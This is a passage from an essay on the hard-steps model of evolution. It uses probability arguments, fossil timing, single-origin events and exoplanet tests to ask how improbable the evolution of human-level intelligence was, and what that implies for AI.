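| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The easy locks take roughly their usual time. The two hardest locks each take about the same time, even though one is ten times as hard as the other, and about that much time is left over at the end.

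This happens because an hour is a very short time to spend on a lock that takes 100 hours on average. Such a lock is about as likely to open in the first minute as in the last, and so is a lock that takes 10 hours on average. Among successes, the difference in difficulty therefore hardly affects the opening times, which depend mainly on several unlikely events having to fit into one hour. Shulman and Bostrom note that even a lock that takes a million years on average could not be told apart from the other hard ones. Substituting it for the 100-hour lock would make successes about 90 million times rarer but would hardly change the times in the last column.

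### The hard-steps model

The same reasoning applies to hard steps in evolution, which usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. Carter did not count eyes as a hard step, because even a crude light detector is useful almost anywhere and should evolve quickly. He thought wings were harder to evolve, but our ancestors did not need them.

Suppose a planet is habitable for a time T, and that intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order. Once the previous step is complete, step number i has a constant chance λᵢ of happening per unit of time. Because the expected wait, 1/λᵢ, is much longer than T, the chance that the step happens in a particular short interval dt is close to λᵢ × dt, however long the planet has already been waiting. The chance that all n steps happen in n particular intervals, in the right order, is therefore about

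λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × (dt)ⁿ

The dates of the steps do not appear in this expression, so every possible set of dates within the window is equally likely. The steps behave like n darts thrown at random at a line of length T and then numbered from left to right. Each dart has a chance t/T of landing before the point t. So if a planet completes all n steps within the window, the chance that it does so by time t is

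(t/T)ⁿ

The n darts also cut the line into n + 1 pieces, which have the same average length because no piece is special. The last piece is the habitable time left over after intelligence arrives, so its expected length is

T/(n + 1)

The expected gap between consecutive hard steps is the same throughout the sequence. A planet with many hard steps should therefore produce intelligence shortly before its window closes, while a planet with few should usually have plenty of time left.

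Carter concluded that there had been only one or two hard steps, because we arrived before half of the available 10 billion years had passed. He had expected several tens, since the fossil record seemed to show steady progress towards civilisation, with a notable advance such as the placenta every hundred million years or so. He considered two possible explanations. The climate might have been due to become uninhabitable long before the Sun failed, or most of the apparent advances might have been unnecessary, since nothing obvious prevents egg-laying animals from building a civilisation. He preferred the second explanation, but later research gave some support to the first. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) accepted evidence that the brightening Sun would make the Earth too hot in about a billion years, and raised his estimate to five or six hard steps.

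The next table applies the two formulas to a window of 5.6 billion years, of which 4.5 billion have passed.

| Hard steps (n) | Expected time left over (billion years) | Chance of arriving at least as early as we did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 42% |
| 7 | 0.7 | just over 21% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.06 | 3 in 10 billion |

Four hard steps fit best, in the sense that the expected time left over matches the 1.1 billion years that actually remain. But our exact date of arrival is about equally probable with four or five steps, and about half as probable with one or twelve. Watson (2008) also gave a best guess of about four, with a limit of about ten. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) cites a calculation by Waltham whose 95 percent confidence interval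 includes as many as 12 steps. The date is therefore strong evidence that there were not dozens of hard steps, but a poor guide to the exact number.

The date of our arrival rules out one way the selection effect might have misled us, which is by hiding hundreds of improbable improvements between the first cells and humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such a history would have used up nearly all the available time. Ordinary natural selection must therefore have been enough between the few hard steps, and it is fast enough in principle. Carter estimated that evolution took tens of thousands of times longer to reach us than it would have under strong selection aimed steadily at that result.

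### Where the hard steps could fall

If our arrival completed the last hard step, the other hard steps should be scattered at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. Even if there were seven hard steps in total, the chance that any of the other six fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is below 1 percent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer with high confidence that this period contains at most one hard step.

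Hanson extends the limit of at most one hard step to the last hundred million years, for which the evidence is weaker. If there were nine hard steps, the top of his own estimate, the chance that a second one falls within that period is about 16 percent.

The period since the first nervous systems is more relevant to AI. If nervous systems are about 600 million years old and there were five hard steps in all, there is about a 56 percent chance that only the last step came after them, a 35 percent chance that two did, and a 9 percent chance that three or more did. The evolution of brains may therefore have required extraordinary luck once or twice, but probably not many times. This agrees with the evidence from clever animals, and it also covers the last stretch of evolution, from such animals to humans.

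The calculation assumes that the last hard step was completed when humans appeared. Hanson points out that brains grew in both mammals and birds after the two groups split about 300 million years ago, so if large brains were the latest hard step, the decisive change should have come before the split. Our ancestors would then have taken only easy steps after it, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

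Several authors have tried to identify the hard steps by looking for evenly spaced changes in the fossil record. Carter's list of six begins with the origin of life and ends with human civilisation. The four in between are:

- photosynthesising bacteria, about 3.5 billion years ago;
- cells with nuclei, by 1.8 billion years ago and perhaps as early as 2.5 billion;
- sexual reproduction, about 1.2 billion years ago;
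- large animals, about 0.6 billion years ago.

The average gap between steps is about 0.8 billion years, close to the time the Earth has left as a habitable planet. Hanson used much of the same history to argue for seven to nine steps, typically only 0.3 billion years apart, and predicted that the Earth would remain habitable for about that much longer.

Two such different counts both seem to fit, which suggests that spacing is a weak test. The model predicts equal gaps only on average, and Hanson calculated that individual gaps should vary by at least 76 percent of their mean. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* found that the gaps between five popular candidate steps average 0.84 billion years and vary by only 0.2 to 0.4 billion years. Gaps between random dates would usually be less regular, so researchers may have chosen the candidates partly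 for their spacing.

Hanson's *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998) argues that the origin of life could have been a hard step even though life appeared well before the average gap between hard steps had passed. With five hard steps, the chance that the first is complete within 300 million years is about one in four.

### How hard the steps were

The dates cannot show how improbable the hard steps were. In the model, a planet's chance of completing all n steps within the window is about

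λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × Tⁿ/n!

Making a hard step a trillion times harder divides a planet's chance of producing intelligence by a trillion. Among the planets that succeed, however, intelligence appears at the same pattern of dates, because the step's difficulty cancels out. Suppose there is a single hard step. If its expected wait is ten times the length of the window, about one planet in ten succeeds. If the expected wait is 10^1000 times the window, one planet in 10^1000 succeeds. In both cases, about 80 percent of the successful planets produce intelligence at least as early as the Earth did.

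Hard Intelligence therefore passes the timing test if its improbability is concentrated in a few steps. It fails if the figure of 1 in 10^1000 comes from a thousand separate steps, each with a one in ten chance, because the probability of arriving as early as we did would then be about 10^-95. In the earlier table of credences, timing should reduce someone's entries for luck on each stretch only to the extent that they expected the luck to consist of many separate steps. Someone who suspects a single extremely improbable event, such as the origin of a particular kind of nerve cell, has no reason to change their entries.

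The test also can't detect improbable steps that had to succeed at a particular moment or not at all. Hanson distinguishes these from trial-and-error steps, where failure today leaves the chance of success tomorrow unchanged. For instance, a planet gets only one chance to form around the right kind of star. Such an event takes no extra time however improbable it is, so its improbability doesn't affect the dates.

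The earlier possibility that most planets get stuck with a poor nervous system design is an example of luck of this kind. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that planets with a good design would have normal timelines. The date of our arrival is therefore evidence against a thousand improbable trial-and-error steps, but not against a thousand one-time events of this kind.

Catastrophes can also hide hard steps. The model treats each step as permanent, but an asteroid might wipe out every species that carries an innovation and send evolution back to an earlier stage. Suppose five hard steps must follow one another without interruption, and catastrophes undo them every 50 million years on average. The rare successful runs then last only about 250 million years on average, because longer runs seldom escape a catastrophe. Within a window of several billion years, a run that short looks like one hard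 step instead of five. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie (2022) found that catastrophes and evolutionary dead ends can make hard steps occur quickly or in clusters, so earlier studies may have counted too few.

If catastrophes affect complex life more than simple life, the steps should also come faster towards the present. The growth in complexity over the past 500 million years, the period that matters most for AI, could then include several hard steps that the basic model would exclude. Shulman and Bostrom accept that catastrophes would make the model undercount hard steps, but they expect the effect to be modest at plausible rates of catastrophe. Longer gaps between catastrophes give evolution many more chances to complete the steps, so intelligence should tend to evolve on planets that had unusually long gaps or where the important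 lineages survived.

### How much depends on the time remaining

The estimated number of steps is very sensitive to how long the Earth is expected to stay habitable. If we arrived at time t and the time left is L, the expected leftover time equals L when the number of steps is t/L, so halving the time left doubles the number. The table keeps our arrival at 4.5 billion years and varies the time left from the 0.3 billion years that Hanson predicted to the 5.5 billion implied by a window of 10 billion.

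| Time left (billion years) | Best-fitting number of steps | Most steps with at least a 5% chance of arriving this early | Chance of arriving this early with 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 | 46 | 1 in 600 |
| 0.8 | 5 or 6 | 18 | 8 in 100 million |
| 1.1 | 4 | 13 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 1.9 | 2 | 8 | 5 in 10^16 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 in 10^35 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a range of 0.8 to 1.3 billion years for the time left, while *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* cites models that give 1.0 to 1.9 billion. Across these ranges, the best-fitting number of steps varies from two to about six, but a hundred is still ruled out.

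Even that conclusion would be weaker if the Earth's window were much shorter, perhaps because some climatic accident would have ended its habitability soon after we arrived, had humans never evolved. Shulman and Bostrom reply that many other planets should stay habitable for longer. They calculate that a star with 90 percent of the Sun's mass lasts about 30 percent longer. If its planets' windows are longer in the same proportion, a chain of five hard steps is nearly four times as likely to finish there, and a chain of a hundred is about 250 billion times as likely. With a hundred hard steps, almost all observers should therefore find themselves on planets with very long windows, near the end of the time available. We are not on such a planet, so the accident would not reconcile our arrival date with a hundred hard steps unless planets with long windows are somehow unsuitable.

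This reply creates a difficulty for the hard-steps model too. About three quarters of ordinary stars are M dwarfs (red dwarfs), which are much smaller than the Sun and burn for far longer. If their planets had windows only ten times as long as ours, four hard steps would be 10,000 times as likely to finish there, and it would be odd that we orbit a star like the Sun. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept the implication that planets around M dwarfs are uninhabitable, and list it as a prediction of their version of the model.

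The estimate also depends on when the window opened. Large animals need oxygen, which was scarce until roughly the last billion years. If the window opened a billion years ago and will close a billion years from now, we arrived halfway through it, and the estimate falls back to one or two steps. Carter rejected this because he thought living things had themselves raised the oxygen level, as a consequence of one of the hard steps. In that case, the wait for oxygen would be part of the time evolution took, and the window would have opened much earlier.

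### Kipping's odds

The hard-steps model assumes that some steps were hard and uses the dates to estimate how many there were. Two studies instead fixed the number of steps and used the dates to estimate how long each one usually takes to happen.

Kipping used two steps, the origin of life and the later evolution of beings who can date fossils and model their planet's future. His window for these steps opens about 4.4 billion years ago, the date of the earliest mineral evidence of liquid water, and closes 0.9 billion years from now, when falling carbon dioxide will kill the plants. He tried dating the earliest life to 4.1 billion years ago, based on disputed chemical evidence, and to about 3.5 billion years ago, based on fossils of microbes. He also applied the correction for our existence described earlier.

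For the origin of life, Kipping compared a process that is usually much faster than it appeared to be on Earth with one that is usually much slower. If the evolution of intelligence is slow, the dates favour fast over slow by

T/(2a)

where T is the length of the window and a is the time from its opening to the earliest evidence of life. This formula gives about 9 to 1 for the chemical evidence. A slightly different one, for later dates, gives about 3 to 1 for the fossils. If intelligence evolves faster, the odds in favour of fast life only increase. Evidence of life 4.2 billion years ago would raise them to 13 to 1, past the 10 to 1 that scientists conventionally call strong.

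The result for intelligence matters more for AI, but it is weaker. Intelligence took several billion years to evolve on Earth, which rules out a process that usually takes far less than a billion. Kipping therefore compared a very slow process with the average over all possible speeds, and found that the dates favour the slow one by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, depending on the prior and the date of the earliest life. He describes this as odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were rerun. These odds are close to even, so they should barely change the view of anyone who has other evidence.

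They also depend on what Kipping assumed before looking at the dates. A prior is the spread of probability someone starts with, and he wanted one that leaned towards neither optimism nor pessimism. He worked with f, the fraction of reruns in which a step happens within the window, and gave each value a weight proportional to

1/√(f(1 − f))

This prior puts extra weight near 0 and 1, on the ground that a step is more likely to be very rare or nearly inevitable than to happen about half the time. But it puts very little weight on extreme rarity. The probability that f is below one in a million is only about 0.06 percent, and that it is below 1 in 10^1000, about 10^-500. The prior almost entirely excludes Hard Intelligence from the start, so the 3 to 2 odds are no evidence against it. The odds concern only whether intelligence would usually take longer to evolve than the Earth allows.

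### A prior that allows extreme rarity

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead gave a log-uniform prior to the expected waiting time for each of four transitions: the origins of life, of cells with nuclei, of sexual reproduction and of intelligence. This prior gives each tenfold range the same probability, so a wait of 1 to 10 billion years starts out as probable as one of 10^50 to 10^51 billion years. They chose it to represent not knowing even roughly how long the waits would be.

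Their results support Carter's view that intelligent life is exceptionally rare. The expected waiting times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many powers of ten. There is a substantial probability that fewer than one habitable planet in 10^24 produces intelligence, which would probably leave us alone in the observable universe. The waits can be this long because, as in the lock example, the probability of the observed dates, given that all four transitions finished in time, levels off above zero as the expected waits grow towards infinity. The dates therefore can't rule out any expected wait for being too long.

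For the same reason, most of the extreme rarity comes from the prior. If a transition took about a billion years, the dates count heavily against expected waits of a few million years, but they barely help distinguish among waits much longer than the Earth's lifetime. The middle of the remaining range is around 10^5 billion years if the prior extends up to 10^10 billion, and around 10^50 billion if it extends up to 10^100 billion. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the prior's upper limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the limits adds information, and that an upper limit is hard to choose without controversy.

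Adding transitions does not solve this problem. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* describes the study as motivated by the assumption that four data points are better than two. Four dates are more informative than two about steps that were fairly quick, but the date of a hard step contains almost no information about how hard it was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defend very high upper limits by pointing to the size of the spaces evolution might have had to search. If a transition requires a specific combination of N yes-or-no features, and partial combinations bring no benefit, the rate of success falls as 2^-N. Their example is a protein chain of 300 units, which has more than 10^285 possible shapes. A random search for the right one would take far longer than the age of the universe.

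Real proteins mostly fold within seconds because natural selection has favoured chains that are guided towards the right shape. The authors reply that before life began there was no selection to provide such guidance. This argument is stronger for the origin of life than for brains, which evolved under selection from the beginning. The authors extend it to language, suggesting that language might have needed a particular combination of genetic variants that were useless individually, but they acknowledge that other researchers think language evolved gradually under selection.

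So the choice of prior depends on the original disagreement. Someone who thinks a smooth path of small improvements leads to human intelligence, as Non-hard Intelligence claims, has reason to give little weight to enormous waiting times, while someone who thinks evolution had to search blindly, as Hard Intelligence claims, has reason to give them a great deal. We can't decide between the two views from the dates alone.

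Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that finding several independent instances of a transition would count against their conclusion, as would evidence that the transitions happened much earlier. Carter suggested testing the number of hard steps by looking for photosynthesis on planets around other stars. The evolution of photosynthesising bacteria is a hard step in his five-step and six-step versions, so these bacteria should be extremely rare elsewhere. If astronomers found them on many nearby planets, both versions would be wrong. His two-step version could still be right, because its first hard step comes after photosynthesis.

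## Whether events that happened only once were improbable

The dates limit how many hard steps there were, but we can't tell from them which changes were hard. Researchers usually try to identify the hard steps by looking for changes that happened only once in the history of life, reasoning that an easy change would have happened again. Most of the changes they propose came before the first nervous systems, so this reasoning matters most for the first stretch.

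### The five usual candidates

In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed three conditions for a hard step. The change must have happened only once, it must depend on many genes, and intelligent life must need it. They required many genes because a trait can look unique if all the other lineages that had it later lost it. They argued that a trait that depends on many genes would leave traces in those lineages.

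Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright compared eight published lists of hard steps in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). They took the five most popular candidates as their working list.

| Candidate | Lists that include it (out of eight) | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 8 | Chemistry that copies itself and evolves |
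| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | 5 | Using sunlight to split water, which releases oxygen |
| Complex cells | 6 | Cells with a nucleus and other internal compartments |
| Animals | 4 | Large bodies made of cells that can swallow other cells |
| Humans | 8 | Intelligence that can build a technological civilisation |

Oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved in cyanobacteria, which are not our ancestors. But we need the oxygen, so photosynthesis isn't independent evidence in the way that octopus intelligence is.

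The first four candidates came before nerve cells, and building an intelligent machine doesn't require repeating them. They matter more for estimating how many planets produce intelligence, but they also bear indirectly on AI. The date when humans appeared suggests that there were only a handful of hard steps in total, so the more of them that came early, the fewer could have occurred during the evolution of brains.

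### How much a single origin can show

We were bound to find at least one origin of anything our evolution depended on, so the only evidence that it was improbable is that we don't find a second. In the earlier example, ten other lineages each had a chance p of making some change. If all ten failed, that favours p = 10^-6 over p = 0.3 by 35 to 1. This figure assumes we would know about a second origin if there had been one.

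Suppose there is a chance u that a change would look unique to us however easy it was. If p is 0.3, the probability of seeing no second origin is then

u + (1 − u) × 0.7^10

If p is 10^-6, the probability is almost 1 whatever u is. The next table shows how quickly the evidence weakens as u grows.

| Chance that an easy change would look unique anyway (u) | Odds for p = 10^-6 against p = 0.3 |
|---|---|
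| 0 | 35 to 1 |
| 10% | 8 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 90% | 1.1 to 1 |

With more lineages, the odds in the top row would grow without limit, but the odds in the other rows could never exceed 1/u. So if easy changes look unique half the time, a single origin can at most double the odds that a change was hard.

Mills and colleagues describe three ways to interpret an event that seems to have happened only once:

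- It really was improbable.
- It was likely, but the first lineage to manage it blocked later attempts, or changed the planet so that nobody could repeat it.
- It happened several times, and the other lineages died out without leaving evidence that we can recognise.

They think some mixture of blocking and lost evidence could account for all five candidates. If so, u is high, and the single origins are very weak evidence that the changes were improbable. This only returns the odds to what they were before anyone noticed that the changes were unique, and isn't evidence that the changes were easy.

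### Origins that left no trace

In *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, Vermeij (2006) tested whether innovations could look unique because evidence of their other origins had been lost. He compared 23 supposedly unique innovations with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, the unique group included the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language. The supposedly unique innovations were significantly older than the repeated ones, as we would expect if extinction gradually removes evidence of other origins.

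Vermeij also checked how many species a group usually contains after it independently evolves a repeated innovation, such as the tooth on the edge of the shell that evolved separately in several groups of predatory sea snails. Among groups that had evolved such an innovation fairly recently and had a fossil record, 50 to 75 percent contained five species or fewer, and a group that small can easily die out.

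Suppose, for illustration, that a change happened ten times, and each of the ten lineages had a one in ten chance of leaving living descendants. If at least one lineage survived, there is about a 59 percent chance that exactly one did. On most planets with survivors, the change would therefore seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues cite an estimate by the palaeontologists David Raup and James Valentine that life itself could have started at least ten times, with all living things descending from one of those origins. Barrow and Tipler's condition about genes doesn't help here, because an extinct lineage has no living descendants to check for traces.

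But the age difference that Vermeij found has other possible explanations. Early innovations may really have been harder to repeat, a possibility he also considered. And if every living thing inherited an innovation, as with the genetic code, no lineage without it remains that could evolve it again.

*Paulinella chromatophora*, an amoeba, shows how biologists might miss a second origin. Plants and most algae carry out photosynthesis in compartments descended from a cyanobacterium that one of their ancestors took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists widely treated this as a unique event until they recognised that *Paulinella*'s ancestors had acquired photosynthesis in much the same way, from a different cyanobacterium, only 90 to 140 million years ago. The amoeba's own genes now encode some of the proteins that its photosynthetic compartments use, a typical sign that a captured bacterium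 has become part of the cell.

Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and colleagues think that if the *Paulinella* lineage had appeared and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise its fossils as evidence of a separate origin. They suggest that some puzzling fossils from that period, usually assigned to our own branch of complex cells, could belong to lineages that began with separate mergers of simpler cells.

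*Paulinella* is a second origin of photosynthesis in complex cells, so it is good evidence that a complex cell can acquire photosynthesis without extraordinary luck. It is much weaker evidence about how complex cells themselves arose. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, raises the possibility that the critical innovation in complex cells was the ability to engulf prey. If so, *Paulinella* inherited that innovation from the same ancestor as we did. Nobody has yet shown that any of the puzzling fossils came from a second origin of complex cells.

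### Early winners

Charles Darwin explained in a letter why we don't see life starting again today. He wrote that any suitable matter that formed now would be "instantly devoured or absorbed". Ecologists call this a priority effect, in which the organisms that arrive first take the resources that newcomers would need.

The best-studied example is phototrophy, the ability to get energy from light, which evolved twice. One kind uses chlorophyll, and the other uses retinal, the light-sensitive molecule in rhodopsins. Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026) asked why it did not evolve a third time in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*. They modelled how much energy each system captures relative to the amount of protein a cell must build for it.

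The retinal system is a single small protein that pumps one proton across a membrane for each photon it absorbs. The core of the chlorophyll system is at least five times as heavy, but it typically pumps two to four protons per photon. In the model, chlorophyll does better in dim light and retinal in bright light. They perform equally well at close to the light level at which retinal becomes unusually common in the real ocean. A new system would probably start out inefficient, so it would lose to one of the established systems at every light level.

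The model also needs an explanation of how the second system got started when the first already existed. Burnetti and colleagues infer that retinal came first. Even a poor chlorophyll system could then have survived because it could build living matter from carbon dioxide, which retinal systems could not. Retinal would have had no such advantage if it had arrived second.

This is a convincing example of an innovation that is rare but not especially difficult. However, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, which Watson still considers a good candidate for a hard step, evolved only once. It requires two chlorophyll systems working together and a unique catalyst that splits water. The first oxygen producers may also have kept out later ones, but nobody has tested that in the same detail. Burnetti and colleagues suggest only that their explanation might apply to the origins of life and complex cells.

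This explanation is difficult to apply to complex cells. The biologists Austin Booth and W. Ford Doolittle have suggested that other near-complex cells once existed, but they called the idea that our own branch outcompeted them all "ecologically naive". The explanation fits the origin of life better. Oxygen from photosynthesis ended the oxygen-free conditions in which life probably had to begin, so existing life may have prevented life from starting again.

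The origin of animals is the weakest of the five candidates. At least four other lineages, including land plants and fungi, evolved complex bodies made of many cells, though none has cells that can swallow other cells. Watson concludes that complex bodies in general were not a hard step, but he acknowledges an argument that animals were especially difficult because they have far more cell types.

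### Waiting for oxygen

If none of these changes was improbable, we need another explanation for why humans arrived so late. Carter could not think of one, but Mills and colleagues propose that the Earth was unsuitable for humans for most of its history, and that each important change could not happen until conditions allowed it.

Their main example is oxygen, which was almost absent from the atmosphere until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago and settled near today's level only about 400 million years ago.

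| Change | Oxygen it needs, compared with today | When the air reliably had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001 to 0.4 percent | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent | Disputed |
| Humans | 53 to 59 percent | About 400 million years ago |
| Open fires | About 88 percent | About 400 million years ago |

The human figure comes from the highest places where people live permanently. On this account, the air has been suitable for us for only the last 9 percent of the Earth's history, so it is unsurprising that we weren't here earlier.

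Oxygen can't explain the timing of the first two candidates, which appeared when there was almost none. Life may have been unable to start until oceans formed and large meteorite impacts stopped. Photosynthesising bacteria may have been unable to evolve until the sea cooled, since modern cyanobacteria can't grow above about 73°C and some chemical evidence suggests the early ocean was at least that hot. But many climate models put the early ocean between 0 and 40°C. If they are right, something else must have caused the delay.

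Waiting for oxygen explains only part of the delay, even for the later changes. The oldest widely accepted fossils of complex cells are about 1.65 billion years old, more than half a billion years after the air had enough oxygen for them. Humans appeared 400 million years after the air became suitable for them. These gaps are short compared with the age of the Earth, but a slow or unlikely step could still explain them.

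The proposal also depends on the earlier explanations of uniqueness. When an environmental barrier disappears, several lineages should be able to take advantage at about the same time. If only one lineage with the innovation exists today, it must have blocked the others or outlasted them.

If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, the wait for oxygen was partly a wait for photosynthesis to evolve. Mills and colleagues think this step may not have been hard, and that once it had happened, oxygen may have been bound to build up in the air eventually. Estimates of how long the first rise in oxygen took range from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions of years.

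If this account is right, we can apply the hard-steps formula to the human window alone. Suppose the window opened 400 million years ago and has 1.1 billion years left. The chance of arriving as early as we did is 27 percent if there has been one hard step since it opened, 7 percent if there have been two, and 2 percent if there have been three. So there were probably very few hard steps while mammals and birds were evolving their brains, although a single step could still have been extremely improbable.

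### Hanson's reply

Mills and colleagues say that they have not falsified the hard-steps model, only offered a testable alternative. Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, grants that any one of the known transitions could have been waiting for the right conditions, because we don't know enough to say otherwise. His objection is that the alternative leaves several wider patterns unexplained:

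- The major transitions are spread fairly evenly through the Earth's history.
- The typical gap between them is about as long as the time the Earth has left as a habitable planet.
- The sky looks empty. Hanson estimates that civilisations visible from far away arise roughly once per million galaxies.

A few hard steps would explain all of these. Hanson thinks that without them, the match between the gaps and the time left could only be a "remarkable coincidence".

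The even spacing is not strong evidence for either side. Mills and colleagues agree that it makes the hard-steps model more plausible. But the gaps between their five candidates are more regular than hard steps would usually produce. This regularity may reflect how researchers chose the candidates.

Suppose there were no hard steps and the time left could have been anything from 0.1 to 10 billion years, with each power of ten equally likely. The time left would then fall within a factor of two of the average gap about 30 percent of the time. With five hard steps, it would do so about 43 percent of the time, because the model predicts the time left only roughly. The match therefore favours hard steps by only about 1.4 to 1. A wider range of possible times would raise this ratio, but the range would have to be enormously wider to make the match strong evidence.

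The empty sky is a more serious problem for anyone who thinks civilisations like ours are common. Mills and colleagues note that most people who search for alien signals aren't surprised to have found none, because they have searched so little. That explains why we haven't picked up a signal, but not why we see no civilisation that has spread across galaxies. In the published version of their paper, they allow that fixed features of a planet, such as its mass or composition, might decide its fate at the start. But they also predict that signs of technology will be common on old Earth-like planets if there are no hard steps. Hanson replies that some enormous barrier must then lie between our stage and visible expansion, and that they never discuss it.

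He is right that their account is incomplete. But a barrier after our stage would be no reason to think that intelligence was hard to evolve, and a rare kind of planet would be no reason to think that it is hard to build.

Watson takes a middle position, keeping the hard steps but allowing for the time the planet took to respond to them. About half a billion years passed between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and an atmosphere with lasting oxygen, and more than a billion between the first complex cells and the modern world of large animals. With these delays included, he estimates two or three hard steps instead of three to six. The simple rule from the last section gives a similar result. Subtracting 1.5 billion years from the 4.5 billion that evolution took, then dividing by the 1.1 billion years still ahead, gives 2.7.

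If oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells were two of these steps, there is room for about one more in everything that followed, including the evolution of brains. Watson is less sure that complex cells were one, because they appeared fairly soon after the oxygen they needed. He also doubts that the origin of life was necessarily hard.

### Looking for a reason why a step would be hard

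Since a single origin is such weak evidence that a step was difficult, it would help to know what might make a particular step difficult. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) propose an answer for the genetic code and symbolic language, which the list of five doesn't treat as separate steps. Carter included the genetic code in his original pair of hard steps.

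Prokopenko and colleagues consider codes that must contain instructions for building the machinery that reads them. Genes, for example, are useful only if a cell has machinery to translate them into proteins, but the instructions for building that machinery are in the genes. The code, the machinery and the feedback that keeps them working together must therefore become established jointly. Using models from game theory, the researchers argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads to such a state, and that populations just outside that range drift away.

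They present this as a conjecture and don't give a probability. Evolution could still find a narrow path quickly if it had enough chances. But the argument has the advantage that it doesn't depend on whether other origins have disappeared. Difficulty in the genetic code would matter little for AI, because programmers already have computers that can read their code. A similar difficulty in language would be more relevant, because language belongs to the last stretch.

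### A test on other planets

Astronomers may soon be able to settle part of this dispute by studying the atmospheres of planets around other stars. Finding life there would be ordinary evidence, as in the earlier example of life on Mars. Mills and colleagues explain what different results would mean.

| What astronomers find on Earth-like planets | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Signs of life are rare | The origin of life was a hard step |
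| Signs of life are common, but oxygen-rich air is rare | Photosynthesis that produces oxygen, or the build-up of oxygen, was hard |
| Both are common, with more oxygen on older planets | Neither was hard |
| Signs of technology are common on old planets | There were no hard steps on the way to civilisation |

Mills and colleagues expect all the stages of the Earth's atmosphere to be common elsewhere, and think a planet's age may determine which one astronomers see. Watson expects that astronomers may find planets like the early Earth, before oxygen built up, but probably none like the Earth since then.

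Watson's result would be harder to interpret. Oxygen might be rare because the bacteria that produce it rarely evolve, or because rocks and volcanic gases on most planets absorb it as fast as it forms. Mills and colleagues accept that if the second explanation is right, a version of the hard-steps model in which the hard steps were geological could still hold.

Astronomers would also learn less from failing to find examples than from finding them. Suppose they found signs of life on 20 old planets but no oxygen-rich air on any of them. They could be fairly confident that fewer than about 14 percent of such planets ever develop oxygen-rich air, but they could not tell whether the share was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10^1000. A few clear cases of oxygen produced by life that began independently would quickly rule out extreme rarity.

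Even then, astronomers would have learned only about the first stretch. Oxygen in a planet's air can be evidence of photosynthesis, but bacteria alone could produce plenty of it. To learn whether brains like ours are common, astronomers would need to find signs of technology.

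## The step from clever animals to human-level intelligence

No surviving species except ours has gone from clever animal to human-level intelligence, so convergence gives no direct evidence about how hard that step is. The step may have been so improbable that it happened only once. One of Carter's two original hard steps was "the final breakthrough in cerebral development", which he placed somewhere on the human line. Or the step may be fairly easy, but the first species to take it prevents others from following.

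### Why there is no second species

Lineweaver thinks that if human-like intelligence were very useful, animals on separate continents would have evolved it independently, as both marsupial and placental mammals evolved sabre teeth. He also points out that dolphins already had large brains for their bodies about 20 million years ago, yet they have still not met his test of human-like intelligence, which is building a radio telescope.

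Suppose an animal as clever as a dolphin needs W million years, on average, to take the last step. The chance that it has not done so after 20 million years is e^(−20/W), which is 2 percent if W is 5, 37 percent if W is 20, and 98 percent if W is 1,000. Dolphins are evidence against a very quick step, but they don't help distinguish a slow step from a nearly impossible one. They may not even be evidence against a quick step, since Lineweaver accepts that an underwater animal without hands might never build a telescope, however clever it was.

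Shulman and Bostrom take seriously the other explanation, that the first species to reach human-level intelligence keeps others from doing so. Humans have caused mass extinctions, no other hominin (a species on our side of the split from chimpanzees) survives, and we are firmly established as the dominant tool-users. Most of the clever animals, except probably whales and dolphins, can handle objects well enough to use tools, so a different first species might also have blocked its rivals. Most civilisations would then share their planet with no other species that intelligent, even if the step from clever animals to human-level intelligence was easy.

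The first species to reach human-level intelligence may be alone even if it doesn't prevent others from reaching it, because too little time has passed for another to follow. Modern humans spread across most of the habitable land in roughly 100,000 years. Suppose ten other lineages were one step from human-level intelligence when we reached it, and each would need another 10 million years on average. The chance that any of them took that step during those 100,000 years is only about 10 percent, so we would probably still be alone.

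Suppression by humans can't explain why no other species took the step in the millions of years before humans existed. But if another species had taken it 5 million years ago and then blocked the rest, its descendants would be asking this question and our ancestors would be among the blocked. As long as the first species usually prevents others from taking the step, every civilisation will find that it was first. The number of intelligent species on Earth then doesn't show how hard the step was, and the time it took is a better guide.

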